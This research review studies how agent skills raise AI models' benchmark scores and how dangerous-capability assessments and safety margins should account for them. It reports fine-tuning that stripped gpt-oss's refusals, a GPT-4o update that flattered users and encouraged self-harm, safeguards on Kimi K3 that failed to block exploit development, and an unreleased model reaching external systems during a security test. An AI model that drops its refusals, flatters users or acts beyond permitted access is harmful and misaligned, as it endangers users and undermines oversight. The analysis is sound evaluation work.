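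In the search conditions, an agent split the task into parts and searched the collection by keyword and by meaning. The search placed 65.5% of the curated skills in its top five results. If the agent gained the distractor condition's 8.1 points only when the search succeeded, the uplift would be about 5.3 points. The measured uplift was 4.7 points, so failed searches can account for most of the loss at this step.

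With 84 tasks, any one of these losses could be due to chance, but the other two agents show a similar overall decline. Kimi K2.5 gained 17.1 points from curated skills and 11.7 from search results that could include them, and lost 2.0 with search results that couldn't. Qwen3.5-397B gained 11.1 and 6.2 points in the first two conditions and lost 0.8 in the third.

Wrong skills might have done harm, but the losses of 2.0 and 0.8 points are far too small to establish that. Claude's 3.0-point gain over its no-skill rate in the last condition is also too small to establish a benefit. If wrong skills did do harm, being selective may have protected Claude, which opened a skill in only 16% of runs in that condition, compared with 38% for Kimi and 55% for Qwen.

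### Rewriting what the search finds

Liu and colleagues recovered some of the lost uplift by having the agent adapt the skills it found to the task. The agent read the search results, attempted the task and judged its own work without access to the verifier. It then wrote new skills that kept the useful parts, and a fresh run used the new skills.

They also tried this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that nobody had designed with skills in mind:

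| Model | No skills (%) | Search results (%) | Rewritten skills (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.7 | 61.4 | 65.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.6 | 50.6 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7 | 44.2 | 49.1 |

In one task, the agent had to split a neural network's calculations across several processors. The search found one skill on how to divide the weights and another on how to write custom gradient functions. When the skills were left as they were, the agent opened only the first, and its solution failed with more than one processor. When it had a rewritten skill that combined the two, the agent passed every test.

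Rewriting also made agents more likely to use a skill. Claude opened one in 41% of Terminal-Bench runs with the original search results and in 75% with the rewritten skills.

Part of the gain could come from the practice attempt, since the agent can write down what it learned about that particular task. The proper comparison is an agent that gets the same practice and writes notes without seeing any skills. But practice can't explain all of it. On SkillsBench without the curated skills, agents got the same practice attempt, yet rewriting changed Claude's score by −0.5 points, Kimi's by +3.3 and Qwen's by +1.8. A language model had rated the search results in that setting as covering less of what the tasks needed, and Liu and colleagues conclude that rewriting works when the search has found something relevant.

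Even good search results don't guarantee an improvement. When the collection included the curated skills, rewriting raised Claude's score on SkillsBench from 40.1% to 48.2% but lowered Kimi's from 33.5% to 26.7%. Kimi may have misjudged which skills were useful. Rewriting requires a full extra attempt at every task. Another method takes less work because it improves each skill in advance, without seeing the task. It raised Claude's Terminal-Bench score to 63.3%.

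### Similar skills and larger libraries

Jiang and colleagues mixed each SkillsBench task's own skills with distractors, varying the total from 5 to 100. The distractors were random, similar to the task's own skills, or deliberately dissimilar.

In one experiment, a search program ranked the skills. In another, agents picked skills without attempting the task, and in a third, they attempted the task with every skill available. The table gives percentages for 5 and 100 skills. The agent results are averages across Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

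| Distractors | Search program's top choice correct | Agents' picks correct | Skills used during the task correct | Tasks passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 97.7 → 84.1 | 78.1 → 69.8 | 25.9 → 4.4 | 31.8 → 41.9 |
| Similar | 70.5 → 53.4 | 53.1 → 43.7 | 34.5 → 3.7 | 41.7 → 39.6 |
| Dissimilar | 96.6 → 93.2 | 78.9 → 77.8 | 28.6 → 1.7 | 35.7 → 36.4 |

Similarity among the skills made selection harder than the number of skills did. Both the search program and the agents did worse with 5 similar skills than with 100 random ones. With similar distractors, Gemini's picks were about equally accurate with 5 skills and with 100, while GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 52% to 32%.

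The third experiment is harder to interpret. With 100 skills available, the agents used 54% to 74% of the right skills, but very few of the skills they used were right. They apparently looked through many skills in each run, which wastes effort but is different from missing the right skill.

The share of tasks passed hardly changed on average, rising from 36.4% with 5 skills to 39.3% with 100. Jiang and colleagues say that an agent can fail with the right skill and succeed with a related one. That is plausible, but the flat scores don't show that agents kept their uplift, because this experiment had no matching condition without skills.

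The uplift may already have disappeared with five skills. Gemini passed roughly 36% to 39% of tasks however many skills were available. In Li and colleagues' runs, the same model in the same harness passed 36.0% without skills and 60.8% with curated ones. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions of SkillsBench. Still, it fits the large loss that Liu and colleagues found with only five skills on view, and suggests that the first few competing skills may cause most of the loss in uplift.

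### Losing tasks after an update

A skill library can also hurt agents that were already doing well. In *EvoHarnessBench*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) added skills in stages and retested the agent on earlier tasks. The skills those tasks needed were still available, so any drop in performance must come from the additions or from chance. They call such drops harness-induced forgetting, although the model itself doesn't change.

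Giving GPT-5 in Codex the full skill library instead of only the relevant skills made little difference to its pass rate. It passed 18.9% of 148 office-software tasks in both cases. On a second set of 68 tasks, it passed 7.4% with the relevant skills and 8.3% with the full library.

The worst loss on earlier tasks was 4.0% of the original score, which is less than one task for an agent that had passed 20. The paper's introduction gives a larger drop for skills, 13.8%, so the exact size is unclear. Adding specialist agents that the main agent could delegate work to caused a much larger loss, up to 34.7%.

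But the test with GPT-5 is weak evidence on whether extra skills distract an agent that uses them, because GPT-5 opened almost none. When each task came with only its relevant skills, GPT-5.5 in Codex opened 82% of them and Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, opened 15%. The benchmark also has only 42 skills, far fewer than a public marketplace.

GPT-5 left many skills unopened partly because of its instructions. Ke and colleagues used GEPA, a method that rewrites an agent's prompt after feedback on practice tasks. With the resulting prompt, GPT-5 opened 31% of the skills, and its pass rate with the full library rose from 18.9% to 23.0% on the office tasks. The new prompt may also have helped in other ways.

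### Why finding the skill looked easy in SkillsBench

Li and colleagues conclude that finding the skill is usually not the bottleneck. In SkillsBench, agents opened at least one of the task's skills in 73% of the runs where skills were available. GPT-5.5 in Codex had the highest rate, 99.2%, and the lowest was 46.4%. About two-thirds of failures occurred in runs where the agent had opened a skill, so most failures had some cause other than not finding one.

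Agents still did better when they opened a skill, passing about 55% of those runs, compared with 38% of the runs in which they didn't open one and 34% when they had no skills. If they had opened a skill every time and passed at the 55% rate, their average score would have been about 5 points higher. That estimate could be too high because agents may open skills more often on tasks they are already likely to pass, but it is close to the 4.2 points that Claude gained when Liu and colleagues loaded the skills for it.

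The main difference from the library tests is that SkillsBench supplies only the skills chosen for the task, and 66 of its 87 tasks have three or fewer. The agent has to decide whether to look at the skills, but it hardly has to choose among them. In a library, it also has to reject skills with similar descriptions, and a search may leave out the right one.

Library size therefore explains much of the disagreement, but adding a handful of competing skills to a library of only relevant ones seems to matter more than growing the library from five skills to a hundred. Beyond the first few competitors, the outcome probably depends on how many similar skills there are and how good the search is.

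### Which condition to use

The right condition depends on who will use the skill and how:

- **Skill loaded in full.** This suits an author comparing drafts, because the agent can't miss the skill.
- **Curated skill available to open.** This is the best match for a person who deliberately installs one skill for a particular job.
- **Library that includes a suitable skill.** This is closest to ordinary use, where an agent has many skills and must decide which to open.
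- **Library without a skill written for the task.** This estimates what users gain when they have an unusual job and only loosely related skills.

SkillBuffBench should let testers compare the curated and library conditions directly on the same tasks. A library result also needs a description of the library, including how many skills the agent sees at once and how many closely resemble the right one. Otherwise, a tester could raise the uplift just by removing competing skills.

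Claude lost 11.1 points of its 15.8-point gain when it had to find the curated skills by searching. Better descriptions, a better search or a person choosing the skill could recover some of those points without any change to the advice in the skills.

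## Do dangerous-capability assessments count the skills a model can load?

An assessment counts only the skills that the assessors supply during the test. If someone publishes a better skill a month later, the model may improve at the task while its official result stays the same. Published rules for assessments don't always address this. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires regular reports on what the company's models can do, but its rules for those reports don't specify which tools or skills the tests should include.

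### What a failed attempt shows

A dangerous-capability assessment tests whether a model could substantially help someone cause serious harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's 2025 rules for its own models, defines severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Assessors can't test for harm on that scale directly, so they use smaller tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists several kinds, including expert-level science questions, security exercises in simulated environments, and experiments in which people attempt a task with or without a model's help.

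The developer then compares the results with a threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards.

If a model succeeds at a test task, it clearly can do that task. If it fails, the assessors have learned only that it couldn't do the task with the prompts, tools, harness and time they gave it. The effort they make to find a better setup is called elicitation. They can never try every setup, so

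$$\text{best score in the setups tried} \;\le\; \text{best score in all possible setups}$$

and the measured result is a lower bound on the model's ability.

SkillsBench shows how low that bound can be. In its task on detecting network intrusions, agents failed all 54 attempts without a skill and passed 44 of 54 with it. Based on the failures alone, a standard calculation that treats the attempts as independent would put the agents' true success rate below about 6%. That calculation was correct for agents without the skill, but even a thousand more attempts without it would not have shown how agents perform with it.

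The bound applies to the test tasks, not to real-world harm. A real attacker faces costs, delays and defenders that a test leaves out, and the UK AI Security Institute warns that performance in controlled tests may not carry over to the real world. A better skill could raise a model's test score without making a real attack much easier.

Leaving skills out of an assessment matters most when the model scored below a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below High in AI self-improvement. A new security skill can't lower the High cybersecurity rating. It is unclear whether skills could raise these models to Critical, the next level up, or to High in self-improvement.

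### Better performance without retraining

The problem predates skills. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques for improving a model after its main training, such as giving it a web browser or asking it to reason step by step.

They compared these techniques by estimating how much more computing a developer would have needed to get the same improvement from a bigger training run. If a model trained with computing $C$ performs as well with a technique as a model trained with $C'$ performs without it, then

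$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Toolformer, for instance, is a fairly small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, maths and questions about time, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train. The gain on those benchmarks was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

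| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training (share of original) | Running cost (multiple) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Learning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on some benchmarks | 0.1% | 1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning prompts | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Agent harness (LATS) | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | 80 |
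| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 |

The two prompting techniques are the most similar to skills, because they change only the text the model reads. Neither requires training, so anyone who can use the model can use them. By contrast, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers and don't have high confidence in any single one. The gains are also narrow, since a calculator helps with arithmetic while more training tends to improve a model at many things. A gain of 20 therefore doesn't make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the computing. The models tested were also older. Today's models already reason step by step and use tools, so the same techniques would presumably add much less.

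The review's policy advice is less dated. Because later techniques can make a released model more capable, Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers keep a "safety buffer" by introducing safeguards before a model reaches the level of capability they consider hazardous.

### Non-model gains, and where skills belong

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, extend this argument. Most of them work at Google DeepMind. They call any improvement that doesn't come from a better underlying model a "non-model gain", and they describe three main kinds:

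- **Inference gain** comes from using more computing to answer each question. One such technique brought a small Qwen model level with larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini.
- **Systems gain** comes from tools, prompts and the program around the model. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a model a code browser and a debugger, was the first language-model agent to find a previously unknown security flaw in real software.
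- **Asset gain** comes from something that the developer and testers don't have, such as classified data, specialised hardware or a government's unpublished expertise.

Goemans and colleagues don't discuss skills by name, but most skills fit their definition of systems gain. A skill that contains restricted know-how would produce an asset gain. The difference matters because an assessor can download and try a public skill but may not know that a restricted one exists.

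A skill can also change how much computing an agent uses. In SkillsBench, Li and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands used 2.2 times as many tokens per run with skills as without them, while Claude Opus 4.7 in the same harness used 38% fewer. Both models passed more tasks with skills. The extra computing might therefore explain part of Gemini's improvement, but it can't explain Opus's.

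Goemans and colleagues argue that these gains weaken any safety system that relies mostly on testing a model before release. Techniques cost much less than training and spread freely once published, and a developer can't predict them all. This argument applies especially well to skills.

The evidence that assets produce large gains is weaker. Goemans and colleagues cite the 2023 review for the claim that specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training. The review does report gains that large, but one came from combining carefully cleaned science and maths data with a vote among many answers, and another came from training a model on human examples of following instructions. Neither involved restricted assets, and both changed the model's weights, which a skill can't do.

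One objection is that the underlying model still sets the limit, since the best-known successes of this kind used models at or near the frontier. The results for skills partly support this. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained only 4.1 points in SkillsBench, and some weak models in other studies got worse. Goemans and colleagues reply that non-model gains let more people reach a given level of capability, even if the best models stay ahead. SkillsBench provides some support for this too. The open-weight GLM 5.1 scored 58.4% with skills, which beat the highest score without them, 51.5% from GPT-5.5 in OpenHands. GPT-5.5 kept its lead by reaching 67.3% with skills. These were ordinary professional tasks, and the pattern could be different for dangerous ones.

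### What the rules require

Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and including capability evaluation results for each one. Each report is a chance to reconsider older models in light of new skills. But the policy doesn't explicitly require new tests, so a report could repeat a result from before those skills existed.

Anthropic also promises an extra analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A new skill for an already released model wouldn't trigger this, even if the skill made the model more capable by the same amount.

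The thresholds use the broader term "AI systems", which could reasonably include a model together with its harness and skills. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give highly specific details of the evaluations that will show whether a system has crossed a threshold, so its staff largely decide which setup to test.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, was more explicit about leaving a margin. It let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which leaves some room for later improvements. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the original policy linked capability levels to required safeguards and committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't provide them. The current recommendations call for a strong argument that a system is safe, which could include a margin for future skills but doesn't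 have to.

OpenAI's 2025 framework addresses elicitation more directly. It treats the result of any one-time attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound, according to a passage quoted in ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. This is the right way to interpret a failed test, but it doesn't show how far the result is below the model's true limit.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, shows that the company considers more than the bare model. It rates Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model at that level. OpenAI explains that "with the right tools and access", Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Those tools could include skills, though the wording leaves this unclear.

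OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August, after an unreleased model reached external systems during an internal security test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Goemans and colleagues say Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is among the frameworks that focus on assessing and reducing risks before release. They note that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also requires monitoring after release. Such monitoring could catch a dangerous new skill if the developer looks for one. They also say developers increasingly ask what a person with certain resources could get a model to do within a certain time. This is more practical than asking what the model's absolute limit is, and an attacker's resources would include any skill that is free to download.

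The UK AI Security Institute warns that it may be underestimating what models can do, particularly in the hands of an attacker, because it often can't fine-tune them, doesn't use as much computing power as possible when running them, and doesn't always try a custom harness.

The Institute used SWE-bench, a set of software engineering tasks, to compare the best models in a basic harness with the best agents that outside developers had built. The outside agents were consistently better. In late 2024, when the difference was largest, they raised the average success rate by almost 40%. An older model in a good harness generally beat a newer one in the basic harness.

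The difference was smaller in the most recent tests. The Institute can't tell whether harnesses now matter less, the benchmark has become too easy, or developers haven't yet built good harnesses for the newest models. Its report covers models released up to October 2025, the month Anthropic launched Agent Skills, so these tests probably involved few or no skills in that format.

### "Not done" and "not disclosed"

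A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards at release. If a card doesn't mention skills, a reader can't tell from the card alone whether the testers used none or used some without reporting it.

Assessors sometimes have good reasons to leave out details. The UK AI Security Institute withholds details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse. A description of the skills that helped a model most in a weapons-related test could itself be dangerous. Anthropic's policy allows it to remove material from the public version of a risk report for reasons of public safety, law, privacy or commercial secrecy. The company promises to disclose that each redaction exists, but readers won't necessarily know whether the missing passage is about skills.

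Anthropic's policy requires an external review when a risk report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The reviewers receive a version with very few redactions and publish their view of whether it contains enough information to assess the risks. They could therefore criticise the report if the model wasn't tested with skills, although the policy doesn't specifically ask them to check for this.

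Even a published score can leave out half of the comparison:

| What the assessor publishes | What readers learn |
|---|---|
| Score without skills | A lower bound that later skills could raise |
| Score with skills | A better lower bound, but not how much the skills helped |
| Both scores | The uplift from those particular skills |
| Only a rating such as "High" | The assessor's judgment, but neither score |

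The score with skills matters more for deciding whether a model is dangerous now, but the score without them helps show how quickly that decision could go out of date. Suppose a model scores 45% with a skill library, and the assessor would worry at 60%. Publishing only the 45% would hide how much the library helped. If the model scored 44% without the library, the skills made almost no difference. If it scored 20%, a lack of know-how was clearly holding it back, and a better library might take it past 60%.

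GPT-5.6's High rating is a judgment of this kind. Readers can't tell from the rating alone whether the testers supplied skills, or how the models would have done without them.

### SkillsBench's seven cybersecurity tasks

SkillsBench offers a direct comparison in a related field. Across its seven cybersecurity tasks, skills raised the average pass rate from 29.5% to 48.4%, a gain of 18.9 points. Almost all of the benefit comes from two tasks:

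| Task | Main use | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---:|
| Detecting network intrusions | Defence | +81.5 |
| Auditing software dependencies | Defence | +59.3 |
| Fixing a known flaw in Erlang's SSH software | Defence | −3.7 |
| Writing Suricata rules to detect data theft | Defence | −7.4 |
| Fixing a known flaw in Druid, a database | Defence | About +1 on average for these three tasks |
| Setting up fuzzing for Python software | Either | |
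| Describing a Linux device driver for a fuzzer | Either | |

(The figure for the last three tasks follows from the other results and the overall average.)

Without the two large gains, the average falls slightly, from about 41% to 39%. With only seven tasks, the 95% interval for the full gain is about 26 points either way under the assumptions of the earlier sample-size illustration, so it includes zero. Li and colleagues advise treating results from so few tasks as descriptive only.

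Five of the tasks are defensive. The other two involve fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it breaks. Attackers can use fuzzing to find flaws to exploit, though defenders also use it to catch flaws before releasing software. In these two tasks, the agent only has to prepare for fuzzing, and skills made little difference to the results on average.

Even the large gains may have little to do with attacks. Li and colleagues include the intrusion task among those where the skill identified the standard data source and a quirk in how to read it. That helps someone analyse past network traffic, but an attacker has to work out how an unfamiliar system is set up, carry out many steps in the right order and avoid detection. A skill might help with any of these, but the seven tasks don't measure whether it does.

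SkillsBench selects tasks on which skills help, so the 18.9-point gain probably overstates how much a typical security skill helps with a typical security task. But a determined attacker wouldn't use a typical skill, because they could try dozens and keep the best. They would also have many to choose from. In Li and colleagues' survey of public skills, testing and security accounted for 9.8% of about a million category labels, although most of these skills presumably serve ordinary purposes such as scanning a company's own code.

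So the benchmark can't show that skills make models 19 points better at cyberattacks, but the intrusion task does show how misleading repeated failures without a skill can be.

### Tests in biology

Biology has a well-established with-and-without test called the human uplift study, in which one group of people works with an AI model and another works without it. These studies usually measure how much a model helps people, rather than how much a skill helps a model. In one run by the UK AI Security Institute, people without a scientific background wrote plans for a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for people using frontier models as for people using only the internet, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9.

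This is good evidence that the models helped people with the written part of the work. It doesn't measure the uplift from a skill, because the comparison group had no model. Measuring that would require a third group using the same model with a skill installed. If the third group's odds were also 4.7 times those of the group without a model, the skill would have added nothing, but a higher ratio would mean the original study underestimated how much the model could help.

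Skills raised the pass rate on SkillsBench's protein-expression task from 11.1% to 77.8%, the benchmark's one clear success in ordinary biology. The task involved only data analysis, with no laboratory work. SkillBuffBench will add two more biology tasks. Neither benchmark is designed to measure dangerous capabilities, and analysing data well is only a small part of what someone would need to make a biological weapon.

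## How should assessors test hosted and open-weight models with skills?

Assessors should give a model the best skills that a capable user could obtain, then compare its score with the danger threshold. A skill's uplift helps answer the separate question of whether the skill itself is dangerous. Open-weight models need a larger allowance for future skills than hosted models do, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model when a better skill appears.

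### Assessing a model and assessing a skill

For a model *m*, the figure that matters is its highest score with any skill in *S*, the set of skills that a particular kind of user could get (including no skill at all):

$$D(m) = \max_{s \in S} \text{score}(m, s)$$

A hobbyist's *S* contains public skills, while a criminal group could also pay an expert to write one. If a model scores 70% on a dangerous task, it hardly matters whether a skill added 5 of those points or 50.

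To assess a skill, testers need to measure its uplift on each recipient and count the recipients it pushes over the threshold. The average uplift can hide both. Suppose a skill adds 50 points to one model and nothing to nine others. Its average uplift is 5 points, but that one model may now be dangerous. Another skill might add 15 points to all ten models and leave every one far below the threshold.

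Testers should also compare the skill with the best public alternative, since a skill that repeats widely available advice adds little danger. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates cheap, accessible capabilities. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models.

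A placebo, meaning irrelevant text of the same length as the skill, is useful mainly for assessing the skill. If the placebo raises scores just as much, taking the skill off the internet achieves nothing. The placebo matters much less for assessing the model, because an attacker doesn't care why the score rose. But assessors still need to make sure the skill doesn't leak the test's answers, because a real attacker wouldn't have them.

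Most existing checks on skills don't test whether a skill helps someone harm others. *SkillAudit* (2026) covers a skill's usefulness, its cost and its threats to the person who installs it, such as stolen data, so a skill with excellent instructions for attacking somebody else could pass. *Dynamic Agent Skills* lists one benchmark of "harmful-but-valid" skills, HarmfulSkillBench, alongside many studies of malicious or vulnerable skills.

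### A threshold illustration

SkillsBench tests ordinary professional work, but its scores can stand in for those of a dangerous-capability test. Suppose the threshold is 45%. Li and colleagues found that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 26.9% without skills. With 87 tasks, the top of the 95% interval is at most about 36%, so the model seems safely below the threshold.

With curated skills, the model scores 50.1%. The interval extends up to about 10 points either way, so the true score could still be under 45%, but the assessors could no longer rule out that the model is dangerous.

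Only 3 of the 18 configurations reach 45% without skills, while 13 do with them. Skills can also change which model is ahead. Without them, the closed Claude Opus 4.8 leads the open-weight GLM 5.1 by 45.7% to 32.7%. With them, GLM 5.1 leads by 58.4% to 54.1%, although chance could explain a lead that small. Developers often justify releasing an open-weight model by showing that it adds little to what existing models can do, but comparing the models without skills may give the wrong answer about how much it adds.

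### Three ways to allow for skills

The easiest policy is to supply the best public skills. This closely matches what an attacker who downloads whatever is available would use, but it is hard to know which skills are best. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a public library for researchers and acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that its skills improve an agent's scientific work. The best public skill also keeps changing, because automated methods such as the one in *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) keep revising skills. The most dangerous know-how may also never become public.

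Assessors can capture some of that private know-how by commissioning skills from experts. But an expert may misjudge what is holding the model back, or write a skill that suits a strong model and harms a weak one. An expert who has seen the test may also include its answers. If the skill doesn't improve results, assessors can't easily tell whether the model is incapable or the skill is poor.

The third policy is to test without skills and add a safety margin. Here is how three margins would work with the 45% threshold, taking the scores with curated skills as the truth:

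| Margin | Configurations flagged | Dangerous ones missed | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 16.6 points (average uplift) | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| 25.7 points (largest uplift) | 16 | 0 | 3 |

Using the average uplift as the margin misses only DeepSeek V4 Pro, since 26.9 plus 16.6 is only 43.5. It also wrongly flags GPT-5.4 Mini, which gained less than average. Using the largest uplift misses nothing, but it flags all but two of the configurations. These results overstate how well both margins work, because the margins come from the same data they are tested on. In practice, an assessor would have to take the margin from other tests, and it might not carry over.

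Margins are even less reliable for narrow tests. One large enough to cover SkillsBench's intrusion-detection task would flag almost any model.

The policies work better together. Assessors could test every model with public skills, commission expert skills for models that come near the threshold, and add a smaller margin to the scores that models get with skills. The margin would then need to cover only skills that the assessors missed or that nobody has written yet.

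### Why the gains don't add up

An attacker can combine a skill with new tools and further training. Measuring each gain separately and adding them could give a total that is far too high or too low.

*CyberFactory* (2026) measured two of these gains on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software. Further training raised an open-weight Qwen 3.5 model's score from 29.6% to 58.1%. Separately, a written skill raised GLM 5.2's score from 43.3% to 46.5%. Adding these gains would not reliably predict how much a model with both would improve, because the experiments used different models and the training and the skill may teach the same methods, in which case the second would add little. The skill may also be worth more than 3.2 points, because GLM 5.2 had 60 minutes per task without it but only 15 with it.

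Training for one kind of work can make a model worse at another. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compared related models on capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden piece of text. The effect of extra coding training ranged from making models substantially worse at these challenges to making them clearly better.

Two improvements can also raise a model's score by more than the sum of their separate gains. Suppose a model scores 20% alone, 25% with a specialised tool, and 20% with a skill that explains the tool. Adding the gains predicts 25% for both together, but the actual score might be 60%, because the skill helps only when the model has the tool. Goemans and colleagues observe that many breakthroughs come from such combinations. For instance, a security agent may need both better methods for spotting flaws and enough computing power to test many exploits.

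If tools, skills and further training can each be present or absent, there are eight combinations. Assessors could try all eight on a small set of tasks, then run the best two or three on the full test. Testing only all three together would take fewer runs, but it would miss cases where the extra training does harm.

### Hosted models

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a partner controls. When an agent opens a skill, the harness sends the text of SKILL.md to those servers, so the host could scan its traffic for known dangerous skills, as far as its privacy promises allow, and block the accounts that use them.

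The host may not see all of a skill, because an agent can run the skill's script on the user's computer without the model ever reading the code. A search for the skill's exact text would also be easy to evade, because users can reword the instructions. In Hu and colleagues' logic problems, rewording made little difference to the skill's benefit.

The host's biggest advantage is that it can still change a model after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI went back to an earlier version after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. If a new skill pushed a hosted model over a threshold, its developer could also return to an earlier version, or it could strengthen the safeguards and keep the model available.

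Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a model without downloading it. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, an AI developer's account of its release policy, explains that the host can still monitor use and revoke access. But customers can bring out more dangerous behaviour by fine-tuning a model than through ordinary access, so the assessment should include fine-tuning.

These powers help only if the host uses them. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government institutes. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards didn't block exploit development or offensive operations.

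A hosted model needs two tests with skills. Assessors run the first without safeguards to measure what the model can do, which determines how strong the safeguards have to be. They run the second with safeguards on to measure whether the safeguards work. If the developer retests often and can act quickly, it can reasonably use a smaller safety margin for future skills.

### Open-weight models

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't recall the copies or monitor their use. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face. People can keep writing skills for such a model for years, so a pre-release test has to allow for skills that don't exist yet.

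Tse and colleagues recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower score than a hosted one. They also point out that less skilled users don't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because a professional team can do it and publish the result. Skills spread even more easily than modified models, because the same few pages of instructions can work with dozens of models. If several models are just below a threshold, one new skill could push all of them over it at once.

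Skills also weaken one of the most promising protections, filtering dangerous material out of the training data. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a 2025 article from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes joint research in which filtering was over ten times as effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. But Tse and colleagues note that filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies while it is running, and a skill is an easy way to supply it. Assessors should therefore give a filtered model a skill that restores the missing knowledge. If the score recovers, the filter protects only against users who don't have that information.

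Written procedures may help open-weight models more than closed ones. *NIBench* (2026) tested 19 models on 56 brain-imaging tasks in the same agent framework, with and without an analysis protocol in the instructions. Removing the protocol lowered the average score by 0.38 for the eight open-weight models and by 0.09 for the 11 closed ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best open-weight score was 0.845 with protocols and 0.658 without them.

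This suggests that a test without skills could underestimate open-weight models the most. But the closed models scored close to 1 with the protocols, which limited how much the protocols could help them. Some of the open-weight models' loss may also come from not knowing which method the grader expected. The researchers tested open-weight models that they could run locally, so the largest open-weight models may depend less on protocols.

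In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. AISI didn't try to optimise its setup for the open-weight models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. Good skills could shorten the gap if they help open-weight models more than closed ones, though attackers could also use them with closed models.

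Developers can gain some time by hosting a model before they release the weights. With GLM-5.3, Z.AI first gave access to vetted security partners, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A developer could also use the hosted period to see which skills people write for the model, while it can still keep the weights private.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

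*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-documented attempt to test an open-weight model at its most dangerous. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, the researchers tried to do what a skilled attacker might do with it. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

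The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained separate versions to be as good as possible at biology, using a web browser, and at cybersecurity, using a computer terminal. They compared these versions with other open-weight models and with OpenAI's closed o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High danger level.

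In biology, training improved many scores, partly because the model no longer refused. The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal tests and did worse than o3 on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four outside tests, its average score was similar to o3's and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528's with a browser.

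In cybersecurity, training on 264 challenges made little difference. The small gain on professional-level challenges could be due to chance, and every version scored below o3. In simulated networks, where an agent must carry out a longer attack, no model succeeded without hints. Other methods, including choosing the best of several possible actions, added no more than four points.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add a small amount of biological risk without substantially advancing what was already possible. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

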